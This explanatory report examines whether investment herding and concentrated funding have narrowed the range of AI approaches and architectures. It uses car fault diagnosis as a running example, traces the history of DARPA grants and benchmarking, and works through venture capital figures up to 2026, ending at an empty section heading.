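# How investment herding narrows the set of AI architectures being explored

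## What it means for AI research to narrow

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build systems for tasks that otherwise take human judgement, such as diagnosing a fault, translating a sentence or planning a route. They have pursued several quite different ways of building these systems since the 1950s, and the research narrows when money and effort settle on fewer of them. Most leading general-purpose systems are now large neural networks trained on text, and most of these networks share a single design, the transformer.

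Narrowing is common in technology and may do no harm. Until recently almost every car had a combustion engine, although inventors had also built steam and electric cars. Sometimes a design wins because it is better, but Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* that it can also win through luck, short-sightedness or poor coordination, and then be hard to abandon after its faults come to light.

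In this report, an architecture is the design of an AI system, meaning its parts, how they connect and how information passes through them. An approach is broader and includes the architecture, what the system learns from and how it learns.

### Six ways to diagnose a fault

Diagnosing a car that won't start is a convenient task for comparing AI approaches, because engineers have tried nearly every approach on it or on a similar problem.

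Symbolic AI reasons with explicit rules and facts that people can read, so anyone can trace how it reached an answer. Luger and Stubblefield give a textbook example with fifteen rules in *Knowledge Base for simple automotive diagnostic expert system*. If the car does not start and the engine does not turn over, the fault lies in the starter system. If the fault lies there and the lights stay off, the battery is bad; if the lights come on, the starter is bad. The program works backwards from the goal of naming a bad part, and the driver types in each fact that a rule requires. None of the rules covers an engine that turns over without fuel, so an empty tank yields no diagnosis. Adding rules helps up to a point, but the textbook chapter *Implementation of rule-based systems* calls the work straightforward with ten to a hundred rules and confusing with thousands. Gong, Su and colleagues (2022),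 in *How to Implement Automotive Fault Diagnosis Using Artificial Intelligence Scheme*, likewise find that rule-based systems are easy to interpret but often perform poorly when the rules are many or the conditions complex.

Bayesian methods put probabilities where the rules were. The builder states how common each fault is and how often it produces each symptom, and every observation then shifts the odds. Suppose a flat battery and a bad starter are equally likely to begin with, and that the lights go dark in 90% of battery cases but only 5% of starter cases. Dark lights then give

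$$\frac{P(\text{battery}\mid\text{dark})}{P(\text{starter}\mid\text{dark})}=\frac{P(\text{dark}\mid\text{battery})}{P(\text{dark}\mid\text{starter})}\times\frac{P(\text{battery})}{P(\text{starter})}=\frac{0.90}{0.05}\times 1=18,$$

or 18 to 1 for the battery. Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, used a network of this kind with nine named faults and ten possible findings. Over 116 test cases, the average probability on the true fault rose from about 0.15 with one finding to about 0.47 with all ten. It went no higher because the network had no means of telling some faults apart. The same probabilities can guide repair. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, show that when exactly one part has failed, the cheapest plan on average is to check parts in order of probability divided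 by the cost of checking. A 20% suspect that costs $5 to inspect therefore comes before a 50% suspect that costs $50.

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down anything about batteries. It consists of layers of simple units, and a numerical weight sets the strength of each connection between them. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a training algorithm adjusts those weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers. For fault-finding, engineers collect recordings and label each with its true fault. *AI-Driven Resilient Fault Diagnosis of Bearings in Rotating Machinery* sets out the usual steps: convert the vibration signal into pictures of frequency over time, train the network on one portion of them, tune it on a second and test it on a third. The trained network then assigns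 each new recording to a fault category. It can be very accurate, but the reason for any one answer is spread across the weights.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is a neural network architecture that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out which parts of the input matter most. It underlies most language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and then usually get further training to follow instructions. To use such models on engine readings, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, first turned the readings into text. They cut the sensor recordings of a simulated petrol engine into short windows and described each window in words and figures, giving the average, the range, the largest jump, and whether throttle and engine speed still moved together. A language model with some extra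 training on such descriptions then named the fault's location and wrote out a reason. The smallest of the four models they tried, with two billion weights, tied with the largest at 81.6% accuracy, while another small one failed to train properly. An engineer can check the written reason against the readings, but that reason is itself generated text, and even a sensible one may not match the computation that picked the label.

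In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. It takes actions and, over many trials, shifts towards those that bring the largest total reward. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) gives the standard formulation, in which a policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In the garage, the actions would be tests and replacements, with a reward when the engine starts and a deduction for the cost of each step. With enough practice, most likely in a simulator, the agent should learn something close to Breese and Heckerman's ordering without being given the formula. The reward has to be designed carefully, because without the deductions the agent could earn the full reward by replacing every part in the car.

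The same approach to AI can be built with different architectures, as work on world models shows. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to theories of human mental models and describes its present use in planning, where an agent tries out actions on the model before taking them in reality. World models can also help diagnose faults when their predictions fail. If the model forecasts a small voltage drop when the key turns and the meter shows a large one, something is wrong. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested this approach on a robotic crane that they watched only through cameras, over 80 normal runs and 160 with a collision or a weakened motor. Their system compares the crane's predicted and actual movement,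 and separately estimates hidden properties such as motor strength. From that estimate they could identify the failing motor with 88% accuracy. They built one version of the predictor as a transformer and another as a recurrent network, an older architecture that reads its input step by step and carries a running summary forward.

The boundaries between these approaches are loose. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. Neurosymbolic AI joins neural networks to explicit reasoning. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) describes one such system, in which experts supply a map of which component affects which, a neural network assesses the signal from each component, and the program follows the map back to the first one behaving abnormally. Any count of the approaches the field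 is pursuing therefore depends on how the person counting separates them.

### Three kinds of narrowing

People who complain that AI has become too narrow may mean that money is going to a few firms, that research is going to a few approaches, or that everyone working within the leading approach is using the same few architectures. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

| How the $100 million is spent | Firms | Approaches | Architectures for language models |
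|---|---|---|---|
| One firm gets $90 million and divides it among rules, Bayesian networks, world models and two designs of language model | Narrow | Wide | Wide |
| Fifty firms get $2 million each; all build language models, half with transformers and half with recurrent networks | Wide | Narrow | Wide |
| Fifty firms get $2 million each and spread out over every approach, but every language model is a transformer | Wide | Wide | Narrow |

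A remedy for one kind of narrowing may not fix another. Breaking up the dominant firm in the first row would not help in the second, where fifty firms already have the same idea. Counting projects can also mislead, because fifty projects that differ only in detail offer less variety than five with fundamentally different approaches. Klinger and colleagues therefore consider how evenly research is spread across topics and how different those topics are, as well as how many there are.

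Writers on the subject do not always keep the three apart. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls language models that generate text piece by piece the dominant "architecture" in general-purpose AI, but generating text this way is a task that both recurrent networks and transformers can do. If every laboratory replaced its transformers with some newer text predictor, that would change the range of architectures but hardly affect the range of approaches. The paper attributes the momentum behind these language models to shared tools and benchmarks (common tests that rank competing methods), which is plausible. It also claims that progress is fastest when researchers explore a greater diversity of solutions, which may well be true but still needs to be shown.

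### Herding and concentration

Funding or research is concentrated when a large share of it goes to a few firms or methods, whatever the cause. One possible cause is herding, in which funders follow other funders' choices instead of acting on their own information.

Agreement among funders looks the same from outside whether or not much evidence supports it. Suppose ten funders are choosing between two approaches that seem equally promising at first, and each runs a private trial with a 70% chance of favouring the better one. If all ten trials favour neural networks and all ten funders invest accordingly, the odds that neural networks are better are (0.7/0.3)<sup>10</sup>, or roughly 4,800 to 1. If instead the first two funders invest in neural networks because of their trials, and the other eight ignore their own results and follow, all the money still goes to neural networks, but the decisions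 reflect only two trials and the odds are about 5.4 to 1.

Suppose instead that nobody runs a private trial, and all ten funders read one equally reliable public benchmark result, judge it honestly, and invest. Their decisions all rest on a single piece of evidence worth 2.3 to 1, so if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, all ten make the same mistake. This is not herding, because no one copied anyone. Stronger shared evidence, such as a public record of repeated success on many tests over many years, would justify ten funders in agreeing even without private trials.

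Both patterns turn up in current AI funding. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that language models have kept improving as developers make them bigger, with little hard evidence that this will stop. An investor could back language models on that public evidence alone, without ever speaking to another investor. The article also quotes Alexandre LeBrun, chief executive of the world-model company AMI Labs, who predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". Relabelling would help companies raise money only if investors responded to the fashionable word more than to the work behind it. The fashion LeBrun predicted was for an alternative to language models, so herding can also push money towards new approaches.

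Funding can be concentrated in a few firms even when investors aren't herding. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few firms can spend that much, however independently their backers think. Investors who copy one another may also spread their money across hundreds of small startups that all pursue the same approach. Funding totals can therefore establish concentration, but evidence of herding has to come from how funders reached their decisions, and above all from what they did when their own information contradicted the prevailing view.

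### What oversight requires

Some critics of narrowing care less about performance than about oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, predict, limit and correct what an AI system does. A system may allow one of these without the others.

Understanding a diagnosis means knowing why the system gave it. A mechanic using Luger and Stubblefield's program can read the two rules that led to "battery". Predicting means knowing how the system will behave on new cases. This is harder, because a person may understand every rule in a set of several thousand and still fail to foresee how they will combine. Limiting means keeping the system's actions within bounds, for instance by letting it recommend a repair but not order the parts. This can work even if nobody understands the system, as long as the bounds hold. Correcting means changing the system so that a mistake does not recur. Someone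 can do this in a short rule base by editing a line, but with a neural network they have to retrain it and check that its other answers have not changed.

The car industry already makes such demands. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, requires traceability, and Abboush and colleagues observe that the opaque decisions of ordinary deep networks are hard to reconcile with that requirement. They hope that a language model's written reasons will let engineers accept or reject a diagnosis on technical grounds. This would help engineers catch errors but give them little insight into how the model works. Similarly, an operator in the crane experiment can learn a good deal about the crane from a readable estimate of motor strength, but little about the network that produced it.

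### What the evidence has to answer

None of this yet shows that narrowing is a problem. Showing that would require knowing whether more variety would have produced architectures that were better or easier to oversee, and what it would have cost.

Nobody can rerun the past decade with the money spread differently, so evidence on whether neglected architectures would have been better will be indirect. The most common example is deep learning itself. Many of its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when suitable hardware, software and data became available. One reading is that a neglected approach may only lack enough computing power to succeed. Another is that deep learning recovered despite neglect, so perhaps good ideas survive without special protection. Whether an architecture is easier to oversee is a separate question,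 since a system can be easy to read and still miss half the faults it is meant to detect. More variety could even make oversight harder. Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that AI modelled more closely on the brain "might be pretty dangerous", and that language models may be safer because they absorb roughly normal human values from human writing.

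Exploring less proven approaches requires grant money, and it also takes researchers and computers away from the leading approach, which is producing results now. Most of the alternatives would probably fail, and a funder would have to pay for those failures without knowing in advance which project, if any, would justify the expense.

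## How public grants shaped the choice of methods

Technology companies now outspend governments on AI research, but for decades the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had more influence than any other funder over which approaches got money. In its early years the agency, founded in 1958 as ARPA, gave large sums to a few researchers it trusted. From the late 1980s it increasingly tied funding to scores on shared tests. Both policies helped some methods at the expense of others.

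### Grants on trust

In 1963 ARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million (over $20 million in 2023 dollars), and much of it went to Marvin Minsky's AI group. Grants of two or three million dollars a year followed for leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions, as Koch and Peterson recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It held no formal competition and demanded no specific results, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, believed in funding people instead of projects. He had taught at MIT and later returned to run the ARPA-funded project that housed Minsky's group.

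The founders of all three laboratories favoured symbolic AI, so ARPA's choice of people also determined the approach it funded. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher who held ARPA grants, remembered meetings where twenty or thirty recipients discussed science for a few days and helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. He acknowledged that outsiders thought the arrangement was political and open only to students of a few leading figures.

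ARPA's staff had few ways to check these researchers' judgement. Koch and Peterson quote Roland and Shiman's DARPA-commissioned history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), on how programme managers assessed AI projects in the 1980s. The managers often lacked the expertise to follow the work, and grant holders had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another in front of the managers. A manager therefore watched how nervous the speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted. If the audience came from the same few laboratories as the speaker, its approval was weak evidence that their shared approach was right.

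Funding on trust could still succeed. ARPA's computing office used much the same approach to support early work on the internet, computer graphics and timesharing (letting many people use one computer at once).

### Why neural networks lost support

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, the best-known early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. His Mark I machine took images from a 400-pixel camera and passed them through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot recognise certain patterns.

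A staircase light with a switch at each end shows the problem in its simplest form. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for up and 0 for down, and suppose a single unit turns the light on whenever

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>t.$$

The light must stay off when both switches are down, so $t$ cannot be negative. It must come on when either switch alone is up, so $w_1>t$ and $w_2>t$. But then $w_1+w_2$ is greater than $2t$, and therefore greater than $t$, so the light also comes on when both switches are up. No choice of weights prevents this, but adding a second layer does. One unit detects that at least one switch is up, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns the light on when the first is active and the second is not.

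Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers would help, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", but they did not prove that a good training method was impossible, and they called for more research on the question.

Neural network research had lost much of its funding before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book usually blamed for ending the field. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969 because he was not promising a large practical pay-off. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and moved to symbolic robotics.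 Bernard Widrow's group was already applying its learning method to antennas and telephone systems. A colleague said that Rosenblatt's remaining grants "melted like summer snow" after the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget restricted military money to research with direct military relevance.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the proofs did not settle the matter by themselves. Researchers could read them as showing the limits of one simple design or of neural networks in general. In his account, the broader reading won because symbolic AI had become an established field with its own authorities and way of allocating resources. Papert also doubted the usual story, which he compares to a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert.

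The dates partly support Olazaran, since a book published in 1969 cannot explain why a grant ended in 1966. But many of its arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s and could have reached funders before the book was published. There were also technical obstacles. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's funding at the naval office, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. More money might have produced a training method sooner, or just a larger machine that nobody could train.

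Engineers went on studying neural networks as pattern recognition after the book, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, and psychologists later took them up as well, so Koch and Peterson go too far in describing them as dead for decades. But neural networks vanished from the AI curriculum. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, the two universities that had received most of ARPA's AI money. The main textbooks of the period covered only symbolic methods. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich gave two sentences to learning programs that start from a random network, and wrote that none had met with any success. A student who learned AI from these books would have had little reason to apply for a grant to work on neural networks.

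### The Lighthill report and the race with Japan

Governments sometimes cut AI funding without meaning to choose between methods. Britain's Science Research Council, for example, wanted to stop funding Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre, so it commissioned the applied mathematician James Lighthill to write a report that would justify the cut. In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of research on how brains work, but opposed ambitious attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

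The report's effects are hard to separate from those of a decision by the US Congress, in the same year, to bar ARPA from work without a direct military purpose. There is also reason to doubt that the field shrank, although popular histories often say that the report set off an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding and interest, on both sides of the Atlantic. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. These figures don't measure funding, and the few laboratories with large contracts may well have suffered, but AI was spreading to many other universities.

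The next surge of public money began with Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build supercomputers for future AI, including ones that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), campaigned to present the project as an economic threat that the United States could meet only with massive public investment. He also co-founded three companies in the field. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent $1 billion, according to Koch and Peterson. Britain launched its Alvey programme, and Europe launched a joint programme called ESPRIT.

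These governments were reacting to another government's choice as much as to results, which looks a good deal like herding. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference panel that there was "deep unease" among AI researchers. He described a worst case in which, within five years, the self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up and every AI startup went out of business. Funding nevertheless continued for several years.

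DARPA planned Strategic Computing on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work at large scale once computers improved. Its speech recognition work went well, but most of the other projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 DARPA dropped its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, although related work at Carnegie Mellon proved useful later. It then moved the money to high-performance computing, and in Roland and Shiman's words, "Numerical processing replaced logical processing as the defining goal." The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the commercial breakthrough that the Americans had feared. Better computers did eventually transform speech recognition and computer vision, but largely through methods that learned from data.

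### Paying for accuracy

Speech recognition research survived despite having little support. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared it to schemes for turning water into gasoline, and in the years that followed it received little public money apart from one programme in the early 1970s. Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends* that by the mid-1980s no American agency would have funded a speech programme that did not emphasise evaluation.

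In 1985 the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed a quick way to measure what the agency got for its money. DARPA would choose a practical problem and reduce it to a task that researchers could attempt, such as transcribing recorded sentences. Each team would build a system and run it on recordings that had not been used to build it. DARPA would count the words each system transcribed correctly, and the team with the most accurate system would win the grant. Every team had to explain its methods to the others. Researchers call this the common task framework, or benchmarking.

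The score was crude because it penalized confusing "a" with "the" as much as confusing "fire" with "hire". Still, it let researchers with very different theories compare their results, and DARPA no longer had to judge a project by how nervous the speaker was.

Charles Wayne, another programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, and BBN Technologies entered a statistical system based on a hidden Markov model. The statistical system unexpectedly won, but by a small margin that could have been luck. The procedure for the March 1987 tests called for 100 sentences, or perhaps about 900 words. At 90% accuracy, chance alone would shift a score by about one percentage point in either direction, and by more if errors came in clusters. Teams could also choose their own grammar and, for systems tuned to one speaker, how much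 training material to use, so the comparison was not strictly like for like. In 1988 DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. From recordings it learns how likely each state is to produce a given sound and which state tends to follow it. To choose between possible sentences, the program applies the same rule of probability that separated a flat battery from a bad starter:

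$$P(\text{words}\mid\text{sound})\propto P(\text{sound}\mid\text{words})\times P(\text{words}).$$

Suppose a recording fits "the chip sank" slightly better than "the ship sank", with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5, but "the ship sank" is 20 times as common. The odds for "ship" are then $(0.5/0.6)\times 20$, or about 17 to 1. Both ratios come from data, so more recordings and text improve the program without anyone writing a new rule.

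IBM had worked on this approach since the 1970s, before DARPA's contests. Much of its training text came from 100 million words of legal documents left over from antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's contest entry. DARPA's contests gave the method a public win that was hard to reject on theoretical grounds, although BBN's winning program also used phonetic and grammatical knowledge alongside its probabilities.

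Scoring methods on accuracy alone favours those that keep improving with more data. A rule-based system might get 10% of words wrong however many recordings its makers have, while a statistical system gets 14% wrong after training on 10 hours of speech, 9% after 100 hours and 6% after 1,000. With enough recordings the statistical system wins, but its score does not reflect the expense of collecting them, the computing time or the loss of rules that a person could read. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from few examples had a visible advantage. Koch and Peterson find that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these plots.

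A funder can change what a benchmark rewards. By the early 1990s, speech researchers had noticed that their first shared test did not reward work on dialects, unfamiliar microphones or adaptation to new speakers. ARPA (DARPA's name at the time) set up a committee to design a test that would reward it.

### Support for an unpopular method

Neural networks returned in 1986, when the psychologist David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight should change. Bell Labs soon trained such networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using them to read cheques.

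By the early 2000s the revival of neural networks had faded, and most researchers preferred Bayesian methods or support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin and have stronger mathematical guarantees. Neural networks were slow to train and often needed many attempts before they worked.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which draws on public and private money, nevertheless started a programme on neural computation in 2004. Hinton led it from Toronto, and Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on the cheque reader, took part. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for Canada partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence.

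In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's group, won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. The design closely resembled one that LeCun had published in 1989, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier network. The group trained it on graphics cards, using 1.3 million labelled images.

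CIFAR's programme is just one good example of a funder backing an approach that most of the field had given up on. Other groups, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland, also kept working on neural networks, so AlexNet or something like it might have appeared without Canadian support. People also remember the programme because it succeeded. Judging the general policy of supporting unpopular methods would require counting those that received public money for years and failed.

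### From several methods to one

To explain why so much research followed AlexNet, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA managers who introduced benchmarking, engineers who built early statistical systems, researchers at large technology companies and critics of deep learning. They also analysed about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords associated with five approaches, then estimated how quickly papers on each were appearing and when that rate changed significantly.

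Until 2012, different AI methods came into fashion in turn. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, then support vector machines, then a more flexible family of Bayesian models. In 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied, while the number of papers on the other methods stayed flat.

If a method's output stays flat while the field grows, its share of the field falls. A method with 200 papers a year out of 2,000 has 10% of the field, and if it still has 200 when the total reaches 8,000, its share is 2.5%. This is a real loss of attention, even if nobody stopped working on the method. The choice of conferences may exaggerate the loss, because many of the 14 are devoted to vision, language or information retrieval, and none are specialist meetings on reasoning under uncertainty or knowledge representation.

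The two sociologists blame the narrowing partly on career incentives. When a paper needs a record score to get attention, the safest plan is to make a small adjustment to the current best system. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough might never come.

AI had used benchmarks for 25 years before it narrowed, which makes it hard to blame them for the narrowing. Koch and Peterson argue that data and computing power were too scarce in that period for any one method to pull ahead, and that reviewers and theorists still gave credit for qualities such as simplicity and efficiency. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, presents the narrowing more as a feedback loop. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large neural networks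 excel. Because these networks are opaque, reviewers find them hard to judge in any other way, so the field relies still more on benchmarks, which in turn favour neural networks.

This account fits the dates better, because the cycle could not start until large networks began to outperform other methods. It does not show how much of the narrowing came from the scoring. If deep learning was much better at the tasks people cared about, almost any sensible test would have led funders towards it. Interviews can establish what researchers felt pressured to do, but not what they would have built under different incentives.

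Koch and Peterson conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress after outsiders began to set its goals, and largely because of that change. They do not claim that more variety would have led to faster progress, and they consider it unanswerable whether such a "monoculture" is better or worse at producing knowledge than a field free to explore.

### Public grants today

Public agencies now have much less power to set the direction of AI. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Government money could still widen the range of approaches if it went to those that companies neglect, but total AI spending does not show whether it does. Finding out would require sorting awards from the US National Science Foundation, DARPA, the European Union and the UK by method. Many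 of them would be hard to classify because, for instance, a hospital study may use a neural network only as a tool.

Public programmes have differed in the methods they support. DARPA has paid for research on AI that can explain how it reaches its decisions, according to Defense Media Network. Governments have also begun to fund public supercomputers for training and running large language models, because universities cannot afford the computing power. These machines will let more organisations do advanced work, but most of that work will probably be on large language models, the approach companies already favour.

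## Where private money for AI has gone

Between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and its release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic raised $5.3 billion in total, according to the venture capital firm Radical Ventures. In the first half of 2026 they raised about 40 times as much. Both companies mainly build language models, so that approach has almost certainly attracted the most money. The amount invested in alternatives is harder to find because investment databases sort companies by industry, not by how their AI works.

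### Before ChatGPT

AlexNet's victory in 2012 made a small number of deep learning researchers very valuable. Google bought two companies as much for their people as for their technology. In March 2013 it bought DNNresearch, a company with no products, which Hinton had formed with the two students who built AlexNet with him. Facebook hired Yann LeCun later that year to run a new AI laboratory. In January 2014 Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind, a London company known for a reinforcement learning program that had learned to play Atari games.

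According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI spent a few years exploring more than language models before it committed to the then-unproven idea of making transformers larger. Anthropic's founders believed in the same idea when they left OpenAI in 2021.

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private companies hoping that a few will be hugely successful, were also moving into AI. Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, give yearly US totals from the financial data company PitchBook. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

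| Year | All US venture funding ($ billion) | AI companies ($ billion) | AI's share | Everyone else ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 12.3 | 15% | 71.4 |
| 2017 | 93.7 | 16.1 | 17% | 77.6 |
| 2018 | 149.7 | 29.9 | 20% | 119.8 |
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 25% | 118.0 |
| 2020 | 176.1 | 49.8 | 28% | 126.3 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% | 237.4 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% | 152.5 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 95.6 |
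| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 110.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 56.8 |

AI's share had more than doubled by 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In 2023, the first full year after its release, American AI companies raised less than in 2021 or 2022. Their share still rose because funding for other companies fell by more than a third. Since then, AI funding has grown enormously, while other companies have continued to raise roughly $100 billion to $115 billion a year.

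Almost all of the recent growth has come from very large rounds (a round is one occasion when a company sells shares to investors). AI companies made up about 43% of US venture deals in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, while their share of the money rose from 65% to 86%. Rounds below $100 million fell from 43.8% of all the money in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026, but their dollar total hardly changed, at about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first six months of 2026.

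So the giant rounds seem to have added to ordinary venture funding rather than drawn from it. Kyle Stanford (2025), in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, similarly thought that the four largest deals of 2025, which totaled $77.5 billion, were probably not diverting funds from other startups, since much of the capital came from large technology companies. On these figures alone, a startup that needs $20 million to try an unusual idea may be no worse off than in 2024, but the figures can't show whether it would have been better off without the AI boom.

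### Two companies, three percentages

Startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $440 billion in all of 2025. The figures come from the business database Crunchbase, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of the $510 billion, or 43%.

PitchBook's data give the same combined amount for OpenAI and Anthropic, $217 billion. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) lists $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second. But Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* cites PitchBook for a much higher share, over 60% of all venture money committed to US startups. That share would require a US total below $362 billion, and PitchBook's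 own total is $412.7 billion.

| $217 billion as a share of | Total ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All venture funding worldwide (Crunchbase) | 510.0 | 43% |
| All US venture funding (PitchBook) | 412.7 | 53% |
| US venture funding for AI companies (PitchBook) | 355.9 | 61% |

The Axios figure is most likely a share of AI money that somebody mislabelled as a share of all venture money. Even 53% may slightly overstate the two companies' share of new investment. Stanford and colleagues point out that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round. Subtracting that $15 billion from both the two companies' total and the US total gives a share of about 51%.

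Other published figures differ too. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of US venture money in the first half according to the PitchBook-NVCA report, 91% according to Fortune (2026) and 81% according to Axios (2026), although all three used the same data. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) puts worldwide funding over the same six months at $560.4 billion, 10% more than Crunchbase does. These gaps make it harder to compare years across different databases, but they are far too small to affect the main finding. Two companies with much the same technical approach got between two fifths and a little over half of the money, whichever total one uses.

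### After the giant rounds

Venture funding reached more companies in the third quarter of 2026. Crunchbase counted $159 billion worldwide, a quarter less than in the second quarter, and $102 billion (64%) of the third-quarter total went to AI, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). AI's share was lower than in the previous two quarters but still 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they took only about a third of all funding, less than OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in the first half. Half of the quarter's funding went to companies founded since 2022.

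In the United States, AI's share of venture investment for the year to date fell from 86% in June to 82.7% in September, when the running total was $515.8 billion, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026). For the cumulative share to fall that much, AI's share in the third quarter alone must have been roughly 70%.

This mostly reflects what the two biggest companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were doing, rather than a small move towards variety. The largest rounds of the quarter were $5 billion each, for the data company Databricks and the research laboratory Safe Superintelligence, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have raised more than that from private investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already filed confidentially to sell shares on the stock market.

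Stanford and colleagues expected each of the two to be worth around a trillion dollars when it listed. PitchBook excludes money raised in a public offering from its venture totals because it treats a stock-market listing as an exit (a chance for early investors to sell), not as a new investment. The totals therefore leave out the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in its offering after taking over the AI company xAI in a deal worth $250 billion. Some of the $75 billion will presumably pay for AI, but SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites. As more of the largest AI companies go public, AI's share of venture funding could fall sharply even if no investor changes their mind about language models.

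### Money from other companies

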